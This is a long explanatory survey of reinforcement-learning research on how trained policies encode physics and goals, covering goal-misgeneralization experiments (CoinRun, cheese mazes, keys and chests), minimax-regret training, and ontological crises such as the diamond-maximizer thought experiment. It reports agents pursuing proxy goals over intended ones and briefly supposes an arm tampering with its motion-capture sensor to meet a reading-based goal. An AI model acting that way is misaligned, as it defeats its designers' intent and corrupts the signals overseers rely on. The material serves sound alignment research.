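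At the start of an episode, the probes did little better than chance. As the hand handled the cube, their accuracy rose above 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for its mass. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that mass matters less to this policy because it flips the cube deliberately. The policy for the simpler block task tosses the block, and its memory contained more information about mass. The information the network kept seems to have depended on the task, as it did with the walking robot's code.

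A finer probe had to place the cube's size in one of eight equal ranges, which requires 3 bits of information. It could read about 0.9 bits from the memory within five seconds, and little more after that. Policies trained with wider randomization tended to store more information about the physics. Across four block policies, a probe's accuracy for size rose from 68% to 83% as the randomization ranges widened, although the policies with wider ranges had generally trained for longer too.

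A probe can show that information is present but not that the policy uses it. For this, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand only had to flip the cube, and disturbed it after the 10th and 30th flips. Without a disturbance, it eventually took about four seconds per flip, some 1.6 seconds less than for its first flip. They tried three disturbances:

- **Erasing the memory.** The next flip took longer, and then the hand sped up again. It rarely dropped the cube, which was already well placed in the hand.
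- **Redrawing the physics.** The hand also slowed down and recovered, but it failed more often than after a memory erasure, probably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics.
- **Disabling a random joint.** Failures jumped and then gradually declined. The hand never quite did as well as one whose joint had been disabled from the start.

These results are good evidence that the policy learns about the physics during a trial and uses what it learns. They are weaker evidence about its goal. The hand kept flipping the cube after its memory was erased because the policy received the target orientation as an input at every step. Its tendency to act on that input must come from the trained weights, which also contain its skill at moving the cube, and no disturbance changed the weights. The probes tested for size, mass, gravity and the length of the time step, but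 not for anything about goals.

### Adaptation over seconds and across falls

Later policies used transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer can adapt "in context", meaning its behavior changes as its record of recent events grows while its weights stay the same. *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) trained one in randomized simulations to choose a humanoid's next action from its past observations and actions. The real robot then walked on varied outdoor terrain without further training.

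Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, extended the record to as much as 18 seconds and let it continue across falls. They trained a single policy on randomly generated robots with two or four limbs, some on wheels. They then tested it in simulation on ten existing robot designs it had never trained on, scoring the distance it covered toward a random destination from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.96, or 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Policies trained specifically on each robot averaged 0.99, and a policy with an older type of memory averaged 0.37. When the researchers locked a knee on a real four-legged robot, it adapted by walking on the other three legs.

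Liu and colleagues also averaged the activity of one layer of the network over 4,096 simulated runs with four humanoids. During the first second, the activity looked similar for all four. By five seconds, it had separated into distinct clusters for the different bodies, although the policy had received no description of them. All the bodies had the same kind of reward (following commands, minus penalties for things like high torque and jerky movement), so the clusters reflect differences in the robots' bodies rather than their goals.

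### One code for many physical systems

Engineers still use the 2021 method. *Feeling Through the Load* (2026) applies it to four-legged robots that carry loads. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) applies a similar method to robots whose bodies change. Its module can estimate either physical parameters or a learned code. Other recent work examines what such codes represent.

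In *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*, Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026) studied a drone policy that summarizes 19 physical parameters in a code of eight numbers. A heavy drone can move just like a lighter one with weaker motors, so they suspected that a code stands for a family of physical systems. They trained a decoder that turns a code into many plausible sets of parameters and compared it with one that gives a single best guess.

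To test the decoders on recordings of real flights, they put the decoded parameters into a standard drone controller and checked whether it would have issued the same motor commands as the policy. In the fastest figure-eight flight, the correlation with the policy's commands was 0.72 for the many-answer decoder and 0.08 for the single-guess one. When they attached a 100-gram weight off-center in mid-hover, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.61. (The training had explicitly encouraged codes from which the physical parameters could be reconstructed, so codes in other policies may be harder to decode.)

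Two other studies also suggest that codes capture the effects of physics. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) describes an encoder that was trained with constant joint damping but still arranged new damping values in order. In the same study, a policy controlling a simulated two-legged walker scored 4,930 with codes estimated from motion and 3,389 with codes computed from the true parameters. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), a policy formed a code from three failed attempts to open a door, and the code still worked when researchers reused it on a different-looking door that opened the same way. A similar code for another task predicted a physical parameter that had never been supplied in training.

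These codes group physical situations by what the robot should do in them. This grouping is useful for control, but it already depends on the task. Two drones that need the same motor commands to hover might need different ones to land, and a code learned only for hovering could fail to distinguish them.

### When a policy must encode a model of its world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that a policy must encode an accurate model of its environment's transition dynamics if it does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals. They also proved that an experimenter can extract this model without looking inside the network, by giving the policy goals and watching what it does.

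The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and dynamics that stay constant. The agent sees the whole state and receives its goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. Suppose that for every goal up to depth *n*, the policy's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The experimenter can then estimate every transition probability *P* with an error of at most

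$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof relies on either-or goals. For example, a robot on a slippery floor might take forward steps that succeed with an unknown probability. An experimenter gives it a goal it can meet either by pressing a left button and then having at most *k* of 100 attempted forward steps succeed, or by pressing a right button and then having more than *k* succeed. An optimal robot presses the button for the more likely outcome. If it presses right for small values of *k* and switches to left at around 70, forward steps succeed about 70% of the time. Repeating this for each state and action recovers the full dynamics. If the true probability is 0.7, the depth is 101 and δ is 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.07.

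Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the extracted models still had low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result doesn't extend to single-step goals. When *n* is 1, the bound is uninformative, and Richens and colleagues prove that any method would have the same limitation. If every goal has to come true immediately after the agent's first action, a policy can be optimal without revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

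The theorem doesn't cover most of the robots discussed so far. Kumar's walking robot has one constant objective. The cube hand receives one flip or turn at a time. Each is a single subgoal, so the multi-step theorem gives no useful bound, and each takes many time steps, so the single-step theorem doesn't apply either. Robots in randomized physics also can't observe friction or mass directly.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided that δ is below one half. The goals in this extension refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. There is also no penalty for taking a long time, so after its first action the agent can do no better than move at random. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold with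 a time penalty, and robot rewards usually favor speed.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the agent plans with the model. It also can't be used to identify the agent's goal, because the experimenter has to supply the goal. Richens and colleagues contrast the theorem with inverse reinforcement learning, which identifies the goal but requires the dynamics. Neither method works from the policy alone. An agent that walks to the right end of a corridor may have the goal of getting there, or it may be looking for cheese that it wrongly expects to find there.

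A similar ambiguity affects the value functions (estimates of future return) that many agents learn. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Richardson and Foerster point out that a value function compresses dynamics and reward into a single quantity. An action with a value of 0.5 might always lead to a state worth 0.5, or it might lead half the time to a state worth 1 and half the time to a state worth 0. They prove that exact value functions for sufficiently varied goals almost always determine the dynamics if there are at least as many goals as states. When each action has only one possible outcome, a single goal can be enough, though perhaps not if its reward is zero almost everywhere. These proofs, too, assume that the experimenter already knows the rewards.

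### A movable cheese signal

To find a goal inside a network, researchers need an agent whose target varies. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner.

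The researchers looked at a layer about halfway through the network. The layer consists of 128 grids of numbers called channels, and in 11 of them, high values marked the cheese's location. To test whether these channels affected behavior, the researchers replaced their values with ones recorded in a different maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

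Mini and colleagues then edited the signal by hand. Setting one of 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding place in the maze, even when the real cheese was somewhere else. But the agent was harder to steer toward places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the actual cheese also worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

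This experiment gives stronger evidence than a probe because the researchers changed the signal and observed the effect. But the signal, which represents where the cheese is, may be closer to a perception than a goal. The researchers also subtracted the difference in activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. This often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese. Adding the difference did not make the agent seek cheese more. Whatever makes the agent approach the cheese, or go to the corner instead, could be elsewhere in the network.

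The agent's choice between cheese and corner was partly predictable. Using three measures of distance in about 5,000 mazes, Mini and colleagues predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for path length. The network had a signal for the cheese that worked across many mazes but pursued the cheese only under some conditions, so a network can represent a target reliably without always pursuing it.

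Richens and colleagues cite *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) as evidence that agents trained without an explicit world model may still plan. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maze agents seek objects with a particular color and shape, sometimes among distractors that give no reward.

*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes experiments that alter a policy's goal input and state input separately. The most accurate goal code is based on the shortest-path distances between the target and a set of landmarks, so adding a wall could change the code for the same target. Even an exact description of a goal can therefore include information about how the world works. Engineers who want to keep the two separate have to choose a description without that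 information, such as the puck's target coordinates.

None of these studies tracked a goal signal while the physics changed. The puck-pushing policy would suit such a test because its training varied both the target and the physics, and its memory doesn't receive the target. Researchers could record the activity that represents a target on a slick table, copy it into the network during a run on a sticky table, and see whether the puck goes to the copied target. Success would show that the network represents a supplied target the same way on both tables. The same test wouldn't work on Kumar's walking robot, which has only had one objective, so there is no activity from a different goal to copy.

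## Experiments in which the intended goal and a proxy come apart

To find out which goal an agent has learned, researchers train it where the intended goal and a proxy require the same behavior, then test it where the two conflict. Almost all of these experiments use simple games and mazes, not robots. They show that an agent can train in a huge variety of levels and still learn the proxy if the two goals never conflict in those levels.

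### A coin at the end of every level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was next to the wall at the right end.

When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped more.

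*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues, repeated the experiment with about 100 million training levels. An agent trained with the coin always at the end still ran to the end, and it scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. But when the researchers spread the coins over the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. Agents learned this whether the coin's position varied a little in many levels or a lot in a few.

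Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the proxy their agent had learned was moving right or reaching the end wall. They made the wall passable, and in all 114 runs in which the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept moving right. This change to the game's physics separated two proxies that had always coincided, but separating either of them from the coin required moving the coin.

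The agent's network had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimates were highest near the wall, and whether a coin was visible had no discernible effect on them. The agent had therefore learned two different proxies, one in the part that chooses actions and another in the critic.

### Cheese, gems and keys

The same researchers trained a mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The mouse went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and the mouse did better as the region grew. A small variation had worked in CoinRun, but here the mouse still partly relied on location until the region was quite large.

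In another maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so location could not serve as a proxy. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had given it no reason to favor either color or shape. Whether the gem was the wrong choice depends on what the designers intended the target to be.

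The third task had keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys and chests were separate objects throughout training, unlike the coin and the end wall, but training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was close to the best strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

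Langosco and colleagues also tested their statistical criterion for separating failures of goal from failures of skill on four kinds of handwritten path through a small grid. The criterion compares an "agent" explanation of behavior with a "device" explanation. It gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the target's old location came from an agent, and 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random. Their definition also requires low reward, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally specify how low the reward must be.

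### Conflicts that appear over time

In some of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the intended goal and the proxy came to require different behavior because an episode lasted longer or the agent changed its surroundings.

One agent collected apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no reward. An agent trained in 25-step episodes saw monsters almost all the time, so collecting shields was nearly always useful. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

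Another agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. As it improved, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time before learning to leave some standing. Chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible required different behavior only once the agent was skilled enough to deplete the trees.

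A third agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and it trained with a partner that knew the order. The researchers later replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and did much worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own negative rewards. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, a failure of skill that did less damage.

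Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gopher, a language model from before ChatGPT. They gave it ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown values, in which the computer prompted the user for each value before giving the answer. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknown values, the model often responded with "What's 6?" Because every example had unknown values, the examples fit both requesting only missing values and always asking a question before answering.

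### Why average return allows a proxy

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved two theorems about how often training has to separate the two goals, then tested them in grid worlds.

They classify levels by whether training on them could discourage the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than a constant *C*. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β after deployment. The dangerous case is a small α and a large β, where the proxy and the intended goal rarely conflict in training but often do after deployment.

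The first theorem concerns training on average return, which is what domain randomization does. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is at most ε, that policy may be one that pursues the proxy everywhere. With *V* for the average return on the intended goal and Λ for a distribution of levels, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy after deployment and satisfies

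$$V(\pi,\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon, \qquad V(\pi,\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C$$

The same reasoning applies as in the corridor, where a policy that always went right lost only 1% of the return when the cheese was at the left in 1% of levels. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most the whole return in the others, so it loses at most α on average in training. It can lose much more after deployment. If *C* is 0.9 and every level is then distinguishing, the policy loses more than 0.9.

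The theorem does not depend on the number of training levels, so even a million levels with different obstacles make no difference if α is zero. The theorem shows only that a nearly optimal score does not rule out the proxy-following policy, not that training will find it. Which policy training finds depends on what the network learns most easily.

### Why worst-case regret does not

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret instead. A policy's regret in a level is its shortfall from the best achievable return there, just as the sim-to-real gap is its shortfall in the real world. The goal of minimax-regret training is to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret over all possible levels. It works like a game in which an adversary chooses the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains on them. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret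 in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

The second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the smallest worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible return after deployment, whatever the mix of levels. If the policy can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mix of levels. The proof doesn't depend on the share α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of optimal under every possible mix of levels is within ε of the smallest worst-case regret.

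The guarantee weakens when the policy can't observe everything about its level, as is the case for robots, which can't observe mass or friction directly. Suppose an arm has to spend time estimating how slippery the table is, and on some tables it loses at least 0.2 of the best return by doing so. No policy can then have a worst-case regret below 0.2. Training on worst-case regret doesn't push the policy to do better than 0.2 on other tables either, so it could lose that much by partly pursuing a proxy, though not more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that Beukman and colleagues' 2024 refinement of the objective could address this.

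### Tests in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three 13-by-13 grid worlds, with walls placed at random in each level, to test whether practical training methods behave as the theorems suggest. They varied α from 0.001% to 10% of levels, and also tried 0% and 100%.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random place |
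| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

They compared three ways of choosing the training levels:

- **Domain randomization** draws new levels at random throughout training.
- **Prioritized level replay (PLR)** keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It draws new levels at random, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest regret. The agent trains only on levels from the store.
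- **ACCEL** does the same but also makes altered copies of stored levels, for instance by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the copies with high regret.

PLR and ACCEL both need an estimate of regret, which depends on the best achievable return in each level. One estimator used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. The other, the "oracle", calculated the true best return, which is possible in a small maze but rarely elsewhere.

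Domain randomization produced agents that pursued the proxy when distinguishing levels made up less than about 10% of training in the corner and keys worlds, or less than about 1% in the dish world. These agents did well in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they scored poorly on the intended goal and well on the proxy, so they failed because they had learned the wrong goal rather than because they lacked skill.

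The regret-based methods generally needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner world, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of random levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower percentages. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three worlds even when only one random level in 100,000 was distinguishing. As the theory predicts, both methods usually chose distinguishing levels much more often than those levels occurred at random.

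The thresholds for domain randomization vary between environments. Langosco and colleagues found 2% sufficient in CoinRun, while in the dish world the threshold depended on how conspicuous the dish was. The agent received each maze as a stack of grids, six identical ones showing the dish and one showing the cheese. When the researchers used a single grid for the dish, agents trained by domain randomization were fairly robust even at small shares. The regret-based methods depended much less on the number of dish grids.

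Longer training also helped a little. In the dish world, at a share of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped producing dish-seeking agents after 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce ε by bringing the policy closer to optimal. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

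### Where regret-based training failed

In the keys world, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it estimated regret from the agent's own best return. Distinguishing levels there had only three chests, so an agent collecting keys seldom opened the chests quickly by luck. Its best return so far was well below the best possible, and ACCEL therefore underestimated regret in the levels where the agent had the most to learn.

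This weakness is hard to avoid, because calculating regret exactly requires knowing the optimal policy. According to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), exact regret is intractable in complex environments, and practical methods rely on rough substitutes. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is one recent attempt to find better ones. *Dreaming in Code* uses "learnability", which favors levels that the agent solves some of the time. This might work poorly if the agent has already learned a proxy goal. A mouse that always goes to the corner almost never finds cheese elsewhere, so levels with cheese elsewhere would look too hard to be worth practicing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody has studied learnability in relation to goal misgeneralization.

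An adversary also can't use levels it can't produce. PLR only replays levels it has drawn at random, so it never finds a distinguishing level when α is zero. ACCEL also failed at zero in the main experiments, because its alterations could change walls and starting points but couldn't move the cheese out of the corner. When the researchers allowed alterations that put the cheese anywhere, ACCEL produced agents with the intended goal even though no randomly drawn level was distinguishing.

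The designers did not need to know that the corner was a proxy, but they did have to let the cheese's position vary. An adversary that controls only a robot's mass and friction has the same limitation as the version of ACCEL that could not move the cheese.

The researchers tested agents in a single maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents trained with the more advanced methods generally reached the cheese in more positions, but even after successful training, some agents failed to reach it in certain positions.

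### Why worst-case return is different

Training on the worst-case return instead of the worst-case regret fails because some levels are impossible. The table compares two policies in three levels, ignoring the small discount for taking longer.

| Level | Best possible return | "Reach the corner": return | "Reach the corner": regret | "Reach the cheese": return | "Reach the cheese": regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
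| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Worst case** | | **0** | **1** | **0** | **0** |

Both policies have a worst-case return of 0 because neither can reach cheese behind a wall, so worst-case return gives no reason to prefer the policy that reaches the cheese when it can. Worst-case regret favors that policy, because neither policy incurs regret on the impossible level. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is low in levels that are too easy or impossible, and highest in levels that are hard but solvable.

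Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed the problem by changing PLR and ACCEL to look for levels with low returns. In most runs in the corner world, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the levels these methods stored, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels. The resulting agents performed poorly even with the cheese in the corner, probably because they rarely earned any reward to learn from. EPOpt, which trains on the episodes with the lowest returns, could have the same problem if some of its simulated robots were physically unable to do the task.

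### Learning several candidate rewards

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that minimax-regret training relies on two assumptions. Developers must be able to train in distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, whether in a simulator or a generated world, and the reward must be correct in those levels. Designers usually check a reward in common situations, so they could miss an error in a rare one. The agent would then learn that error if the adversary concentrated training on rare situations.

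Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used an approach in *CoinRun* that needs no reward in the new levels. They trained an ordinary agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A simple program that kept moving right, with some jumps, got it in 55.5%, so most of the agent's successes were probably accidental.

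Their alternative, ACE, works in four steps:

1. The agent trains with the coin at the right end and records which situations earned reward.
2. It explores 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward, and records what it sees.
3. The algorithm compares the two sets of records and produces two candidate reward functions that both fit the original training. In this case, one rewarded reaching the right end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
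4. A person looks at a picture of a high-scoring situation for each candidate and picks the right one. The agent then trains briefly in the new levels, using the chosen reward.

The ACE agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels. A "prudent" version, which pursued the average of both candidates instead of having a human choose between them, got it in 65.4%. In one level, the ACE agent went back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall.

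The person supplied only one bit of information, which was useful because one of the two candidate rewards was correct. This is easier to arrange in a game with one coin than in a situation with many plausible goals. ACE also had to see levels in which the coin was away from the end, although it did not need the correct reward for those levels. It still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The experiment did not include an agent trained on the true reward with randomly placed coins, so it is unclear how many of those misses were failures of skill. ACE is proprietary software from Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong and his co-author Rebecca Gorman worked, which makes the result harder for others to check.

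### Which proxy an agent learns

More recent work tries to predict or detect the goal an agent has learned. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a given color and shape, such as a red cross, in a new maze each episode. Some agents then trained on a second object. To find out which goals the agents had learned, Brown and Young tested them on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

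The agents had never had to choose between the objects in such pairs during training, but their choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than color, whereas Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite with their yellow gem.

Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the current goal's features only until that goal is valuable enough. The table shows the model's predictions when color and shape are equally easy to learn, all values start at 0, and training stops when the goal's total value reaches 1.

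| Feature | Value after training on a red cross | Value after further training on a red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.25 |

After the first stage, a red ring is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so the second stage adds only another 0.5, split between "red" and "ring". The agent ends up valuing crosses more than rings, even though its latest training was entirely about rings. In the trained agents, too, older values tended to persist, and a shared feature tended to limit how much the agents learned to value the new one.

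In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others. Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, and it predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals and used a single type of network.

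*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a way to spot a proxy by reading the policy. Its method, SYMPOL, trains policies as decision trees, which people can follow rule by rule. In one test, the target was always in the top right corner of a grid and the lava was always in the same place. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve this exact grid but not to find the target in general. Readers could see this without moving the target, although the researchers also built test grids with the target and lava in random places. The rules of a policy for a walking robot or a robot hand would be much harder to read.

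### Varying the physics and the goal separately

No published study appears to vary the physics and the link between goal and proxy independently. The grid-world experiments come closest. Their random walls changed where moves led, which counts as a change of dynamics in the theorems about inferring rewards, and the researchers controlled α separately. With α at zero, the mouse did not learn to follow the cheese, even with random walls. But the researchers never compared random walls with constant ones, and walls are a poor substitute for friction or motor strength because the agent can't see those.

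Researchers could train four groups of robot policies on the puck task, two with constant physics and two with randomized physics. In each pair, one group would always have the target in the far left corner, and the other would have it somewhere else in a small share of episodes. They would then test every policy with new target positions, on both familiar and unfamiliar tables.

The simplest prediction is that randomized physics would determine whether the puck arrives and the varied targets would determine where. The two might also interact. Randomized physics makes the task harder, so training may stop further from the optimum, with a larger ε. By the first theorem, the proxy could then persist at a larger α, so these policies might need more episodes with unusual targets to learn the intended goal. But a policy that has to correct its pushes on many tables might rely more on the target's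 coordinates, and so need fewer of these episodes.

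## When the agent's description of the world changes

Raising the friction coefficient changes how far a puck slides, but the world still contains one table, one puck and one target. The reward depends on the puck's position, so it is still defined at any friction setting. The theorems about inferring rewards rely on the set of states staying the same. A change of ontology replaces those states, so the old reward function is undefined on the new ones.

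*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent's goal may have no definite meaning in the new model, and the agent can't plan until the goal is defined there.

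### The diamond maximizer

In a well-known thought experiment, which Armstrong credited to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in the AXRP interview, an AI tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The AI is assumed to have unlimited computing power, to set practical difficulties aside.

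The AI's designer knows about atoms but not about nuclei. In the AI's models of possible universes, each atom is a basic object with a code for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function, which scores outcomes, counts the atoms coded 6 whose lists contain exactly four other atoms coded 6. If a universe has no such basic atom objects, the count is always zero.

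The AI then runs experiments and discovers nuclear physics. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and would go on making diamonds. But the AI's new models contain protons, neutrons and electrons, and nothing with the code 6. Let *p* be the probability the AI gives to universes without basic carbon atoms, *c* the constant utility it assigns to them, and *D*(*a*) the amount of diamond it expects from action *a* in the remaining universes. The expected utility of the action is

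$$EU(a) = p\,c + (1-p)\,D(a)$$

The first term is the same for every action, so the AI picks the action with the highest *D*(*a*), however close *p* is to 1. If *p* is 0.999999, its choices depend entirely on universes that it gives a one-in-a-million chance. The delivery robot's hidden bonus for sunny days had no effect on its behavior because it, too, was the same for every action.

The remaining universes would be strange, because they would have to produce the results of the nuclear experiments using only basic atoms. The simplest may be a universe containing a gigantic computer, built from such atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to make diamonds outside that computer. Its resulting behavior in our universe is hard to predict, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds. An AI that could only consider universes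 of basic atoms would behave the same way, since giving a universe zero probability leads to the same choices as being indifferent to everything in it.

What the AI needed was utility rebinding, which means redefining the terms of a utility function so that it applies to a new model of the world. Here, "carbon atom" would become "nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons". Nobody has a general formula for doing this, and even this simple case involves a choice. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, and the old utility function doesn't settle whether diamond made from it counts. The AI could ask its designer, but it might have to rebind "designer" too. (Alex Turner has described how an AI might come to value diamonds through training, without a handwritten utility function.)

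A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the agent changes its theory of what causes them. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, not the readings, which an agent might manipulate. If the puck-pushing arm's goal were to make the motion-capture system report the puck at the target, the goal would still apply however the arm's theory of physics changed, but the arm could also achieve it by tampering with the system.

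### Translating a utility function between two models

De Blanc proposed a way to rebind a utility function automatically when both models have a finite number of states. The old model has a transition matrix *T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> for each action *x*, and a matrix *A*<sub>0</sub> that gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The new model has matrices *T*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup> and *A*<sub>1</sub>. The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

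$$U_1(s') = \sum_{s} \phi(s\mid s')\,U_0(s)$$

To find φ, the method also uses a map in the other direction, written φ<sup>−1</sup> although it may not be an exact inverse. With good maps, each model can simulate the other. An agent could translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, and it would get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. The method therefore chooses the maps that minimize

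$$\sum_{x}\Big[D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big) + D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1}\big)\Big] + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}\big)$$

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of the matrices. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra matrix in the last two terms, which makes the dimensions disagree. These terms follow the description in the paper's text.)

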